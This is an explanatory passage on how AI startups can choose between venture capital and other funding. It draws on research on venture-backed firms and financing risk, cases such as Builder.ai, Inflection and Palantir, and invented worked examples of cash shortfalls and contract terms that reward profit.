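The increase was larger outside California, Massachusetts and New York, the states with the most venture capital. By contrast, the San Francisco Bay Area, New York, Los Angeles and Boston received about 86% of US venture money in the second quarter of 2026, based on PitchBook-NVCA's city figures. New companies in the exposed industries also had nearly 25% fewer employees at the end of their first year, and their founders became less likely to mention fundraising skills in their online profiles.

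Bena and colleagues think AI reduces the need for outside money by doing work that once required more staff. If so, someone may build the lift-inspection tool even if every large fund rejects it. In *Technifying Ventures* (2025), Ando, Dinlersoz and colleagues similarly found in census data that advanced technology affects many more firms than venture capital does.

Bena and colleagues also sorted startups whose products depend on generative AI:

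| What the startup offers | Share of these startups |
|---|---|
| AI for a particular industry or kind of work | 57.0% |
| Software with substantial features of its own around a language model | 19.1% |
| Tools for building AI products | 10.0% |
| Autonomous agents | 9.6% |
| Platforms for generating content | 1.8% |
| Core models, infrastructure or data | 1.3% |
| Thin wrappers around another company's model | 1.2% |

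Very few companies build core technology, but they receive much of the money. Specialized products are by far the most common, so a lack of venture funding has clearly not stopped people from starting companies to build them. Many of these companies may still be too small to make much use of what they have learned about their trade.

The low figure for thin wrappers does not necessarily contradict Dua's complaint, because she was talking about venture-backed companies and the study covers a broader group. The researchers' software also classified startups partly from their websites, where few founders would admit that their product adds little to the underlying model.

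Nearly 95% of these startups depend on outside AI services to a meaningful or high degree. Venture money can therefore help a small company that never raises any, by subsidizing the supplier whose models it rents. If investors stopped the subsidy and the supplier's prices rose, the company could lose its margin.

The study counts new companies, not profits, and its company-level data end in 2024. It can't show how many of the new companies survived or whether they would have done better with venture money.

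### Products that never got funded

Venture databases mainly record companies that raised money. If the lift tool's founder gives up after ten rejections, the product may leave no public trace, and nobody will know whether it would have made a profit. If the founder changes the pitch to a global inspection agent and gets funded, the database will list an AI company but leave out the original lift tool.

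Broader sources have gaps too. Bena and colleagues started with about 260,000 startups but found enough public information on only 44,000 to check how they used AI in their own work. A company with a busy website and many job postings is easier to classify than one that serves a few hundred inspectors and publishes little about itself. Bena and colleagues' larger business database includes ordinary small firms, but it records details such as industry, location and number of employees, and little about the product.

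Researchers can therefore show where venture money went, but showing what it displaced is much harder. Venture firms could help by opening their records of rejected pitches. They would let researchers compare the profits of the companies a firm funded with the profits of those it rejected because their market was too small.

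## Judge what happens if the next round does not come

Researchers rarely see the pitches that venture firms reject, but they can use US census records to roughly compare companies that raised venture money with similar companies that didn't. This comparison helps show how likely a funded company is to fail, and when.

Puri and Zarutskie (2008), in *On the Lifecycle Dynamics of Venture-Capital- and Non-Venture-Capital-Financed Firms*, used Census Bureau records covering every US business with at least one paid employee. They followed companies started between 1981 and 2001 until each one closed, was acquired, went public or reached the end of the records in 2001. Using a database of venture deals, they identified 12,865 venture-funded companies among about 12.2 million. Despite their small number, venture-funded companies accounted for nearly 10% of US employment by the late 1990s.

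Many venture-funded companies have depended on investors from the start. Of those that started between 1995 and 2001 and had tax data, 47% had no revenue in their first year, compared with 7% of other companies. (Puri and Zarutskie write "over 50%", but their own counts give 47%.) Even in industries such as retail and finance, roughly a third had no revenue that year.

### Funded companies and their unfunded twins

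Puri and Zarutskie also paired each funded company with a similar unfunded one, since a software startup and a hairdresser have little in common. Both companies in a pair were in the same narrow industry and region, and had the same age and number of employees in the year the funded company first received venture money. This produced 7,632 pairs, about half of them in their first year of business.

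| | Venture-funded | Unfunded |
|---|---|---|
| Average employees when paired | 21 | 22 |
| Average employees five years later | 76 | 27 |
| Average sales five years later, in 2000 dollars | $10.6 million | $4.5 million |
| Share of sales left after payroll, two years later | 52% | 64% |
| Share of sales left after payroll, five years later | 58% | 65% |
| Failed within five years | 22% | 31% |
| Failed within ten years | 28% | 36% |
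| Listed on a stock market within ten years | 10% | 0.4% |

The funded companies grew much larger, but they were less profitable in the first few years and never clearly became more profitable than the others. Payroll is a crude measure of cost because it leaves out rent, materials and marketing. For manufacturers, the census also recorded materials, rent and equipment, and with those costs included, the funded companies again earned less on each dollar of sales.

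Puri and Zarutskie also found no significant difference in profitability between funded and unfunded companies that were about to be sold. That result is weak because only 65 funded and 10 unfunded companies had the necessary sales data.

Venture money seems to have kept companies alive at first. After allowing for industry, year and age, Puri and Zarutskie estimate that a funded company was less likely to fail than a matched unfunded one in each of the first five years or so, and more likely to fail after that. A later draft puts the turning point at four years. The raw figures clearly show the early advantage but not the reversal. About 5.5% of the original companies in each group failed between the sixth and tenth years, so the claim that investors eventually lose patience depends on the statistical model.

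The ten-year failure rates in the table are also too low, because many companies were still young when the records ended. Among companies that started between 1981 and 1987, 50% of the funded ones and 56% of the unfunded ones failed within ten years.

When funded companies did fail, they left more people out of work, with an average of 33 employees shortly before closing, compared with 17 at the unfunded companies. Puri and Zarutskie counted a company as a failure if all its workplaces disappeared from the records, even if a buyer took its technology. The venture database listed about 30% of these failures as acquisitions, but counting them that way did not change the pattern.

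### What the pairs leave out

Two companies with 20 employees in the same industry can have very different prospects. Investors see the founder's record, the technology and the size of the plan, but Puri and Zarutskie couldn't match companies on any of these. They also had too little sales data to match on revenue. Some owners of unfunded companies may never have wanted to grow. The study therefore can't separate the effect of venture money on a company from what investors saw in it beforehand.

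The data are also old. In the published version, *On the Life Cycle Dynamics of Venture-Capital- and Non-Venture-Capital-Financed Firms* (2012), Puri and Zarutskie extended them to 25 years and found that the performance gap narrowed after the internet bubble but didn't disappear.

AI companies may differ further from those in the study. A payroll measure would leave out the $14 million a year that Harrow, the invented coding-tool company, pays its model supplier. An AI company can also grow quickly without hiring many people, so its headcount is a poor guide to its size. The funded companies in the study that went public were about five years old on average when they did, while venture-funded companies that listed in 2025 had typically waited almost eight years since their first venture round, so investors may now also give up later.

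### How a sound company can run out of investors

A company can fail for lack of money even if nothing is wrong with its product. *Financing Risk and Innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2017) calls this financing risk and shows how it can arise when investors expect one another to withdraw. In October 2008, during the financial crisis, a partner at Sequoia warned a colleague that any company without a year's cash was in trouble.

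This example illustrates Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's model with invented dollar amounts and the probabilities they use to draw their graphs. A company needs $10 million a year. Each year there is a 50% chance that a buyer appears, a 20% chance that the project fails and a 30% chance that neither happens and the company needs another $10 million. A buyer pays $30 million if investors are still funding such companies, but only $10 million if they aren't, because the founders then have no other option.

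Investors can all see whether money is plentiful or scarce. Whichever it is, there is an 80% chance that it will be the same next year. When money is plentiful, the company's value after subtracting the cost of funding it is:

*V* = [*a*(*qH* + (1 − *q*)*L*) − *x*(1 + *r*)] / [(1 + *r*) − *q*(1 − *a* − *f*)]

Here *a* is the chance that a buyer appears, *f* is the chance of failure, *H* and *L* are the high and low sale prices, *q* is the chance that money stays plentiful, *x* is the yearly cost and *r* is the 10% return that investors require.

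| What investors expect (invented figures) | Value after funding costs | Do they invest? |
|---|---|---|
| Money will always be available | $5 million | Yes |
| Money is plentiful but may dry up | $2.3 million | Yes |
| Money is scarce but may return | −$3.5 million | No |

The product, its cost and its chance of failure are the same in every row. In the last row, each investor rightly refuses to invest because the others are likely to refuse.

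This result depends on the low sale price. If a buyer would pay $30 million even when money was scarce, a single year's funding would be worth $3.6 million more than it cost, even if no other investor ever followed. Investors would therefore fund the company both this year and next, and pessimism about the next round would be mistaken. A company with several eager buyers, or one close to covering its own costs, is much less exposed to this risk.

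A richer investor doesn't necessarily solve the problem. A fund with $20 million can pay for two years, but after the first year it has to decide whether to spend the second $10 million, and it will refuse for the same reason as everyone else. A binding promise to pay for both years would help, since buyers would know the company had money. But the founders might then spend the second $10 million after the project had failed. With a 20% chance of failure, the expected loss is about $1.8 million in today's money.

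A promise of funding costs investors more when the company is more likely to fail, so they are least willing to protect the most experimental companies. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf predict that in bad times fewer companies will raise money, but those that do will raise more relative to their spending.

This theory describes how a funding shortage affects companies and assumes the change in investors' mood. It doesn't imply that most companies that run out of money were sound. The model includes weak companies that investors would refuse at any time, and founders who have just failed to raise a round will naturally prefer to blame the market.

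### Private funding after the fall in AI shares

The falls in AI suppliers' shares in October and early December 2026 could affect private companies by lowering the sale price in the model. A listed company whose shares have fallen has less to spend on acquisitions, and a startup can expect less from a stock-market listing.

Private investors had not pulled back much by the end of November. Funding for European technology companies nearly doubled that month to €11.9 billion (Tech.eu, 2026). New York startups raised $1.02 billion, and AlleyWatch (2026) calculates that they had already raised $8.92 billion more in 2026 than in all of 2025. More than half of November's money went into Series B rounds, so it wasn't confined to the oldest companies.

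But the European increase came largely from one $5 billion round for the AI drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs, and the number of deals fell. Israeli startups raised a little over $900 million in November, compared with a monthly average of nearly $1.2 billion for the year so far, according to Globes' *Israeli startups raised over $900m in November* (2026).

Investors were also concentrating their money before shares fell. Worldwide venture funding reached $698 billion in the first nine months of 2026, while the number of deals fell by 23% (Dominguez, 2026, *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%*). Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf predict fewer deals and larger rounds in bad times, but they also expect total funding to fall, and it was at a record. The simpler explanation is that investors were very eager to invest in a few AI companies.

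November's figures can't show whether the fall in shares will cause a shortage. Investors and founders often agree on a round weeks or months before they announce it, so some of these deals probably predate the worst of the fall. The first months of 2027 will be a better test, especially for companies that have to raise money again then.

Some companies can last longer than others without another round. Anthropic raised a record sum in its November listing, and Discovery Loop has enough to fund years of research. OpenAI expects to spend far more than it earns until 2030, so it depends much more on investors' confidence. A small company with eight months of cash and a product that still needs two years of work is in the most danger.

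### What a company can do when cash runs short

Harrow brings in $20 million a year, pays $14 million for its model and spends $30 million on everything else. Suppose its cash has fallen to $12 million, enough for six months, and no investor will fund it on its old terms. It owes a bank $5 million. Its investors own 40% of the shares and have liquidation preferences totalling $60 million, while the founders and employees own the other 60%.

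**Harrow can cut costs.** If it halves its other spending to $15 million and pays $2 million in severance, it has $10 million left and burns $9 million a year, so its cash lasts about 13 months. If it had made the same cuts six months earlier, with $24 million in the bank, its cash would have lasted 29 months. A founder who still hopes to close a round has a reason to wait, because the cuts will slow growth while investors are looking at it. Dismissed staff receive severance, and Harrow keeps paying lenders and suppliers as usual.

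If Harrow then raises its prices by 25% and loses a tenth of its customers, its gross profit rises from $6 million to $9.9 million, and the remaining $10 million lasts almost two years. The extra money comes from customers, so no shareholder has to sell or give up anything. Because its margins are so thin, Harrow could lose 45% of its customers and still make as much gross profit as before. Its revenue would then fall by nearly a third, which an investor who values companies by their growth would see as a disaster.

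**Harrow could accept a lower valuation.** New investors might offer $15 million at a valuation of $30 million before their investment. They would own a third of the company, and the founders' and employees' stake would fall from 60% to 40%. The money would go to the company, not to existing shareholders. The round would also add $15 million to the preferences, so ordinary shareholders would receive something only if the company sold for more than $80 million, up from $65 million before the round.

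If the company is sold for a disappointing price, the bank gets paid first, then investors with preferences, then ordinary shareholders. The buyer may separately offer the founders jobs and bonuses, so they can do well even if their shares are worth nothing.

**Harrow can license its technology and let staff leave.** A larger company pays Harrow for the right to use its code and hires the founders and best engineers. The fee goes to Harrow, and its board decides how much to pass on to shareholders. Harrow continues to exist with its debts, its customers and the staff the buyer didn't want.

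If Harrow closes, it sells what it can and uses the money to pay its debts. The order of payment depends on the country and the contracts, but lenders with a claim on the company's assets usually come first, wages often rank ahead of suppliers' bills, and shareholders come last.

| How it ends, without a new round (invented figures) | Bank | Investors | Founders and employees, for their shares |
|---|---|---|---|
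| Sale for $100 million | $5 million | $60 million | $35 million |
| Sale for $40 million | $5 million | $35 million | Nothing |
| $40 million licence fee, all paid out | $5 million | $35 million | Nothing |
| Closure with $8 million left | $5 million | Nothing | Nothing |

In the last row, staff and suppliers share the remaining $3 million. If they are owed $7 million, they lose $4 million. If Harrow had shut down with $14 million left, it could have paid everyone in full and returned $2 million to investors.

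The choices run roughly from those that keep Harrow independent to those that end it, but a founder shouldn't try them one at a time. A sale can take months, and a buyer who knows that Harrow has three weeks of cash will offer very little. It makes sense to start looking for buyers while cost cuts and price rises still give the company time to refuse a bad offer.

### Builder.ai

Builder.ai, a London company that promised to make building an app "as easy as ordering pizza", had raised more than $500 million, according to TechInformed. Its backers included Microsoft and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, and its last round valued it at about $1.5 billion, according to The Edge Singapore.

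In October 2024, Builder.ai borrowed $50 million from lenders led by the Israeli firm Viola Credit. Bloomberg's *Startup Builder.ai Overestimated Sales by 300% to Creditors* (2025) reports that the lenders had seen a forecast of $220 million in sales for that year, but the company later disclosed that it had sold only about $50 million. The Financial Times, as cited in DealStreetAsia's *Potentially bogus sales, revised down revenues triggered Builder.ai collapse*, put the revised figure at about $55 million and reported signs that some sales might have been invented. The company also lowered its reported 2023 revenue from $180 million to about $45 million.

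The founder, Sachin Dev Duggal, stepped down as chief executive early in 2025, and existing investors put in another $75 million in March. The new chief executive, Manpreet Ratia, cut operating costs from $40 million to $21 million a quarter and the burn from $32 million to $16 million, according to a leaked memo quoted in Silicon Canals (2025). Ratia had also negotiated a 50% discount on $88 million in overdue bills from Amazon's cloud service, with payment spread over 18 months.

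In May the lenders stopped the recovery by taking most of the company's cash. Ratia's memo puts the amount at over $40 million, while Bloomberg's *Microsoft-Backed Builder.ai Set for Bankruptcy After Cash Seized* (2025) reports $37 million. Another $5 million was in India, where currency controls limited its use. Builder.ai couldn't pay its staff that week and began insolvency proceedings.

If the $16 million burn was also per quarter, the $42 million Bloomberg reported would have lasted about eight months, or less after the first payments to Amazon. Ratia says the lenders repeatedly promised support and then relied on technical breaches of the loan agreement. But Ratia had a strong motive to blame them, and Bloomberg's unnamed sources say the revenue revision was one reason the lenders acted. By moving first, the lenders recovered most of their $50 million. Staff were left waiting for wages,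 and Amazon lost the payment plan.

Builder.ai's collapse is useful as a warning about debt. Shareholders who lose confidence can refuse to put in more money, but a lender with rights over a company's bank accounts can take out what is already there. The collapse is a poor example of financing risk, because investors had learned something very bad about the company itself.

### Inflection and Character.AI

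Inflection, which made a chatbot called Pi, raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 at a reported valuation of $4 billion. In March 2024, Microsoft hired two of its three founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, along with most of its roughly 70 employees. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, nearly all of it for a licence to use Inflection's models. Inflection stayed in business under a new chief executive and turned to selling AI services to companies.

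Inflection's investors reportedly got back slightly more than they had put in. The company had raised about $1.5 billion, far more than the licence fee, so much of any full repayment must have come from money that Inflection hadn't yet spent. Founders who make such a deal before the cash runs out can protect their investors in a way that Builder.ai's founders could not.

The investors in Character.AI, another chatbot company, did better. In August 2024 Google hired its two founders and part of its research team, and reportedly paid about $2.7 billion to license its technology and buy out its shareholders. The deal valued Character.AI at about $2.5 billion, two and a half times its 2023 valuation.

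Buyers like these deals because they get the people and the technology without taking over the rest of the company. The deals may also attract less attention from competition authorities than an ordinary takeover, although this is no longer certain. In September 2024 the British regulator decided that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff counted as a merger, but cleared it.

What happens to an employee depends a lot on whether the buyer wants to hire them. The others may keep their jobs and shares, but in a company that has lost its leaders and the exclusive use of its best technology. Customers may also be left with a product that keeps its name but not the people who built it.

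### Palantir's move from losses to profit

Palantir, which sells data-analysis and AI software to governments and companies, started in 2003 and raised private money for years before listing its shares in 2020. It lost $1.17 billion that year, mostly because of share-based pay connected with the listing. It made its first full-year profit, $210 million, in 2023.

Palantir became profitable in 2023 by holding costs down while sales grew. Its revenue rose by about $320 million from 2022, to $2.2 billion, while its operating costs rose by only about $40 million. This turned an operating loss of $161 million into an operating profit of $120 million. Interest on its cash supplied most of the rest of its 2023 profit.

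Palantir's gross margin was about 80%, compared with Harrow's 30%. It also had plenty of cash and never had to choose between a bad sale and closure. Its first profitable quarter came at the end of 2022, before it launched its platform for large language models, so the generative AI boom doesn't explain its turn to profit.

Palantir took 20 years to reach its first annual profit, which is a useful comparison for anyone who expects an AI company with a 30% gross margin to become profitable before its next round. But one success isn't enough to estimate how many other loss-making companies will do the same.

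### Companies that neither raise money nor close

Carta counted 966 shutdowns in 2024 among US startups that used its software, up from 769 in 2023. Part of the increase may come from growth in the number of companies on Carta, and the figures leave out companies that stopped operating without telling anyone. Many startups that raised money in the 2021 boom would also have been running out of it by then.

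A larger group of highly valued companies has survived without a new valuation. According to NVCA, 41% of US unicorns at the end of 2025 had not raised money since 2022 or earlier. Some may have become profitable and no longer need investors. Others may be cutting costs to avoid a round that would reveal how far their value has fallen.

Sales of existing shares give some idea of how far prices can fall. Shares in companies that last raised money in 2021 or 2022 traded 54% to 59% below their old prices in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web. Capital One, a US bank, bought the financial-technology company Brex for $5.2 billion, 58% below its peak valuation of $12.3 billion.

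Other figures from the same quarter look much healthier, but they cover only companies that managed to raise money or sell. Only 13.1% of venture rounds were priced at or below the previous round, the smallest share since 2022, and the median company that found a buyer sold for 1.9 times its previous valuation, up from 1.2 times. Neither figure includes unicorns still operating on money they raised in 2021, however much value they have lost.

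The stock market offered few of these companies a way out, since listings in mid-2026 were well short of expectations, according to NVCA.

An employee at such a company should be very cautious about the old valuation. If it was $2 billion in 2021 and the shares have since lost 55%, the company is worth about $900 million. The most useful questions are whether revenue now covers the company's costs, how much it owes lenders, and how much investors would take from a sale before ordinary shareholders got anything.

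## Choose how much to raise, and from whom

Before the first round, a founder can still choose a plan that doesn't depend on a second round. Such a plan usually leads to a smaller company, but the founder keeps more of it.

Suppose a founder has two plans for the same AI product. Without venture money, the founder keeps 80% of a company that has a 50% chance of being worth $32 million and is otherwise worth nothing. With venture money, the founder ends up with 15% of a company that has a 3% chance of being worth $2 billion. Otherwise, a larger company hires the team and the founder gets $1 million.

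The first plan has an expected value to the founder of $12.8 million and the second just under $10 million, so a founder who goes by expected value will turn the investors down. The investors then offer to buy $5 million of the founder's own shares as part of the round. Because the round's price is high, the sale reduces the founder's final stake by only one percentage point.

| Founder's choice (invented figures) | If the plan succeeds | If it fails | Expected value |
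|---|---|---|---|
| No venture money | $25.6 million | Nothing | $12.8 million |
| Venture money, no share sale | $300 million | $1 million | $10 million |
| Venture money, $5 million sale at the round's price | $285 million | $6 million | $14.4 million |
| Venture money, $5 million sale at a fair price | $138 million | $6 million | $10 million |

The sale reverses the founder's choice, although the company's chance of success is still 3% and its profit prospects haven't changed. The founder received $5 million for shares with an expected value of $600,000. The investors who bought them will lose money on average unless the chance of success is 25% or more.

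At a fair price, the founder would have to sell more than half of the 15% stake to raise $5 million, and the expected value would stay at $10 million. A cautious founder might still accept, as with Marlow's gambles. By the same square-root formula, a fair sale raises the venture plan's worth to the founder from $2.2 million to $7.4 million. Staying independent is worth $6.4 million.

Whether the new choice is bad for the company depends on how much the venture plan costs. The venture-funded company has an expected value of $60 million, compared with $16 million for the independent one. If the venture plan uses $50 million of investors' money, it nets only $10 million, and the share sale has led the founder to choose the less profitable plan. If it uses $20 million, it nets $40 million, and the sale has helped a cautious founder choose the better plan. A founder who is offered cash in a round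 should therefore first compare the plans without that cash.

### Where else the money can come from

| Source of money | What the founder gives up | AI products it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Speed, because the company can spend only what it earns | Tools that run on a rented model and sell within weeks |
| One small round | Perhaps a fifth to a third of the company | Software for one industry that needs a year or two of work |
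| Debt | Fixed payments, however sales go | Products with steady subscriptions and a good gross margin |
| Grants | Time spent applying, and some freedom to change the project | Scientific, medical and public-interest research |
| A corporate partner | Often exclusive rights | Products that need the partner's data, machines or customers |
| Repeated venture rounds | Most of the company, over time | Frontier models, robots and other costly products with huge markets |

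Midjourney, which sells subscriptions to an image generator, is probably the best-known AI company to have funded its growth with revenue from customers. David Holz founded it in 2021. Around 2024, The Information reported that it had made more than $200 million in revenue with 40 employees and no outside investors. AI Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) gives much higher figures, $500 million and 131 employees, but no source, so the older revenue figure is safer. Both sets of figures work out to roughly $4 million to $5 million in revenue per employee.

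Holz had advantages that many founders lack. He had already co-founded Leap Motion, which raised more than $120 million of venture capital, according to the business database GetLatka. Midjourney was also profitable by August 2022, according to AI Magazine, before it had many strong competitors. By March 2026, its next model was months late. The Information asked whether the company could survive competition from Google and suggested that Holz might have to accept venture capital after all.

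*Magnific passes $300M ARR, eyes $1bn and its first outside funding* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Magnific, a Spanish company formerly called Freepik, has not raised a round since 2010. Its annual recurring revenue passed $300 million in November 2026, up from $230 million in April. The chief executive, Joaquín Cuenca, says the company makes a profit before interest, tax and depreciation but spends "hundreds of millions of dollars" generating what users ask for. If that means at least $200 million a year, computing costs equal at least two-thirds of its recurring revenue.

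Cuenca values having "no timer on us", though he may raise money in 2027 if it would help the company grow faster. Unlike a new startup, Magnific also had an existing business to pay for its move into AI. Owners can also get cash by selling their own shares. The investment firm EQT took a majority stake in Magnific in 2020 by buying shares from Cuenca's partners, and never put new money into the company.

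Customer funding works on a smaller scale too. Outward Intelligence, which automates market research, reached $1 million in revenue without venture capital, according to eWeek's *Outward Intelligence Hits $1M With Bootstrapped AI Startup Model* (2026).

Funding from customers and a small round doesn't suit a company that wants to train a frontier model, because it has to spend most of the money before it has anything to sell. If training cost $1 billion, a $3 million round would cover 0.3% of it. Marlow, the invented insurance-software company, made $400,000 of gross profit in its first year and would need about 2,500 years at that rate to save the rest. Midjourney avoided much of this cost by training models mainly for images and video, and Magnific did so by running many models from other companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba.

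### One small round or several large ones

The hypothetical lift-inspection tool needs $2 million before its customers cover its costs. With $400,000 more for delays, its founder could raise $2.4 million once and never need investors again. Investors who took 30% of the company would get $6 million from a $20 million sale. Since the tool has a 50% chance of success, they would get $3 million on average, a small gain on $2.4 million after several years. The founder may therefore have to approach individuals or very small funds, and perhaps sell shares at a lower price.

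Raising far more than a product needs has seldom earned early investors large returns. The venture firm Bison Ventures looked at 200 first rounds of $100 million or more from the past 15 years, according to Pipeline Road's *Billion-Dollar Seeds Rarely Deliver Venture Returns, Data Shows* (2026). Only about 1% returned ten times the first investors' money, compared with nearly 4% of the ordinary financings in Correlation Ventures' sample. The comparison is rough, because 1% of 200 is two companies and many of the others haven't exited yet. A very high starting price is also harder to multiply by ten.

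A company that raises little at first can still raise large rounds later. In *How David Tisch's BoxGroup turned a $750K bet on Cursor*, Garfinkle (2026) reports that the venture firm BoxGroup turned an early $750,000 investment in the coding startup Cursor into $1 billion, more than 1,300 times its money. Cursor raised much larger sums once it was clear that programmers wanted the product. Repeated rounds suit a company like Cursor, which has a very large market and well-funded rivals. But Cursor is one of the most successful venture investments ever, so its history isn't typical.

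### Debt, grants and partners

Venture debt looks like a way to raise money without selling shares. *The Leveraging of Silicon Valley* (Davis, Morse and Wang, 2018) describes typical loans of $1 million to $10 million at 10% to 15% interest, repaid over two to three years. The company usually pays only interest for the first six months, and the lender may also get the right to buy a few shares.

Suppose Marlow borrows $2 million for three years at 12%. It would pay $20,000 a month for six months and then about $77,500 a month. Because Marlow keeps 40 cents of each dollar of revenue, it would need about $194,000 of monthly revenue to cover the later payments alone. It averaged $83,000 a month in its first year.

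Venture lenders don't expect a company like Marlow to repay them from its revenue. An internal presentation from Silicon Valley Bank, a large venture lender, named the borrower's next sale of shares as the main source of repayment. Venture debt therefore lets a company delay its next round but makes that round more necessary.

Borrowing to delay the next share sale can be worth the cost. Evalve, which made devices for repairing heart valves, borrowed $4 million soon after raising $12 million from investors. Its chief executive said the loan gave the company time to reach a critical milestone and sell its next shares at a higher price. The healthcare company Abbott bought Evalve for $410 million in 2009.

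Davis and colleagues found that early-stage startups with venture debt went back to investors for more money 82 days sooner than others. An extra $125,000 of debt was associated with a 6% higher likelihood of shutting down, although startups that survived were 7% to 10% more likely to find a buyer. Startups with low valuations were more likely to borrow, so existing problems may explain some of the shutdowns. Debt is safest for a company that can repay it from subscription revenue, and such a company may not need venture capital.

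A company that receives a grant gives up no shares and doesn't have to repay the money. Grants suit work that a public body or charity wants done, such as a diagnostic tool for a rare disease, even if the market is small. But a funder may take many months to decide and then expect the company to carry out the project in its application. In a market where products change every few weeks, that project could be out of date before the money arrives. Founders who become good at winning grants can also neglect customers, as can those who become good at raising rounds.

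A corporate partner may provide customers as well as money. Clark reports in *Discord’s Midjourney Deal Could Supercharge Its Revenue* that Midjourney grew to almost 15 million users through the chat service Discord, which also earned money from the relationship. Midjourney got a place to sell its product without giving up any shares.

Partners often ask for exclusive rights in return. Suppose an insurer offers Marlow $1 million more than the cost of adapting its software if Marlow sells to no other insurer for two years. If Marlow could otherwise have sold to ten insurers at $60,000 a year, it gives up $480,000 of gross profit and should probably accept. If it could have sold to 40, it gives up $1.92 million and should refuse.

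### An experiment on AI and the need for capital

If AI makes companies cheaper to build, more founders can rely on customers or one small round. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) tested this with 515 startups in an online programme run by INSEAD, a business school. Buteau's *ai adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work* reports that about half had launched a product and about a third had revenue.

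Every startup received about $25,000 of computing credits and other tools, along with three hours of technical training a week. The researchers randomly chose 255 of them for weekly one-hour workshops on how other companies had reorganized their work around AI. One example was Ranger, a software-testing company that automated much of its service and so put off raising venture capital. The other 260 startups spent the hour on standard business lessons, such as how to define their customers.

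Over about ten weeks, the startups in the AI workshops found 44% more uses for AI than the others and completed 12% more tasks. They were 18% more likely to win paying customers, and their revenue was 1.9 times as high. Their founders also wanted 39.5% less outside capital, or about $220,000 less, which implies an average of around $340,000, compared with $560,000 in the other group. Their demand for staff didn't change.

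One startup built a system to check compliance and price bids without hiring any technical staff. It went from no revenue to $40,000 from four customers during the programme, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*

Because the researchers assigned the workshops at random and few startups dropped out, the workshops probably caused these differences. But the gains in revenue were largest among the top tenth of startups, and a few large gains can raise an average a lot. For example, if ten of 100 startups raised their revenue from $1,000 to $10,000 and the other 90 stayed at $1,000, average revenue would be 1.9 times as high. The actual gains were spread more widely than that, but a typical founder shouldn't expect revenue to nearly double.

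The 39.5% figure is based on what founders said they would need. *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation*, the plan Kim, Kim and Koning (2025) registered as the programme began, defines demand for capital as "investment expectations". Gains in investment, like those in revenue, were largest among the most successful startups, so those startups may have raised more even though the average founder wanted less.

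Ten weeks is also too short to show whether a company will become profitable. The registered plan includes a more informative check of which startups are still operating six months after the programme. Thinking Aides' *The Mapping Problem* points out that the study counted completed tasks but did not measure their quality or count errors. A startup that replaces an expert reviewer with AI may seem to need less money until it loses a customer over a serious mistake.

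### Smaller teams still raise plenty of money

Two other studies from 2026 suggest that companies with fewer staff don't necessarily raise less. *AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) compares startups built around AI with others of the same age and industry. Among companies from the startup programme Y Combinator, those built around AI had 25% fewer employees, with relatively more engineers and fewer managers and junior staff, but similar valuations.

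HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?* reports that, in a broader sample of venture-backed companies, AI companies had only 12% fewer staff than the others. They raised at least as much money, and their valuations per employee were 76% higher. A 12% smaller team would by itself raise the valuation per employee by only about 14%, so most of the gap seems to come from investors paying more for AI companies. That isn't evidence that each employee produces more profit. Kim and Koning warn that their results are correlations.

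In *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026) followed 94,789 US startups founded between 2018 and 2021 and estimated how much of each startup's work generative AI could affect. After ChatGPT's release, a startup whose work was entirely exposed cut its staff by about 8% relative to one with no exposure, but its total capital raised grew by about 50% more. For the average startup, with 31% of its work exposed, these estimates imply about 13% more capital.

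These companies may have needed the money for computing or faster expansion, or investors may have offered more to companies that were doing well. Gupta and colleagues found signs of higher sales per employee but did not measure profit. Investors may therefore offer more money to a founder who needs less of it, and the founder has to decide how much to refuse.

Small first rounds may also be getting easier to find. After ChatGPT's release, venture firms that specialized in the more exposed industries made first investments that were about 12% smaller, and made 7% to 8% more of them. The total they invested did not clearly change.

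### Terms that reward profit

A founder who takes venture money can still agree to terms that make profit more rewarding, but each of these terms can be gamed, so the details matter.

Investors can limit how many shares the founder sells. If the founder in the opening example could sell only $500,000 of shares at the round's price, the venture plan would be worth an expected $10.4 million, and staying independent would again be the better choice. The limit could rise once the company has covered its costs for a year. A founder could avoid the limit by borrowing against the shares or persuading the board to pay a large bonus, so it should apply to loans and pay too. Banning sales altogether would probably go too far if the founder has no savings.

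An investor can also tie the next payment to customer retention and gross margin instead of total growth. Harrow, the invented coding-tool company, might receive $10 million if 85% of the customers who paid full price a year ago still do, and if its gross margin rises from 30% to 50%. Discounts wouldn't help it meet these targets. But Harrow could reach the margin target without cutting costs if it recorded $4 million of its $14 million model bill as research. It could also switch to a cheaper, worse model just before the test and collect the payment before customers left.

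The contract should therefore state which costs count, and measure margin and retention over the same full year. Comparing both with the company's cash burn would reveal costs that had only moved to another line of the accounts. Retention is harder to protect from manipulation, because Harrow could turn away every customer who might leave, including some who would have been profitable, or lock customers into long contracts that they regret.

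Another useful term is a fixed definition of revenue. It might count only subscriptions that customers are already paying for under contracts of at least a year, after partners take their share. A founder could still inflate this figure by giving a pilot customer a one-year contract and a private side letter that lets the customer leave after a month. Two startups could also buy $500,000 of software from each other every year, and each would report $500,000 more recurring revenue without gaining any cash. To prevent this, the founder can promise to disclose all side letters and any customers that are also suppliers. A company that charges by use needs a separate measure, because this definition would leave out even its most dependable customers.

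These terms will work only if investors have a right to see the books regularly, and even bank statements can mislead. Harrow pays its model supplier about $1.2 million a month, so if it delayed one payment until after a quarter ended, its quarter-end bank statement would show about $1.2 million more in cash. Investors would need a list of unpaid bills to notice the delay.

A venture manager who is raising a new fund may prefer not to ask why a company's gross margin has fallen. If the company sends the same figures to all its major investors, at least one will probably be willing to ask.
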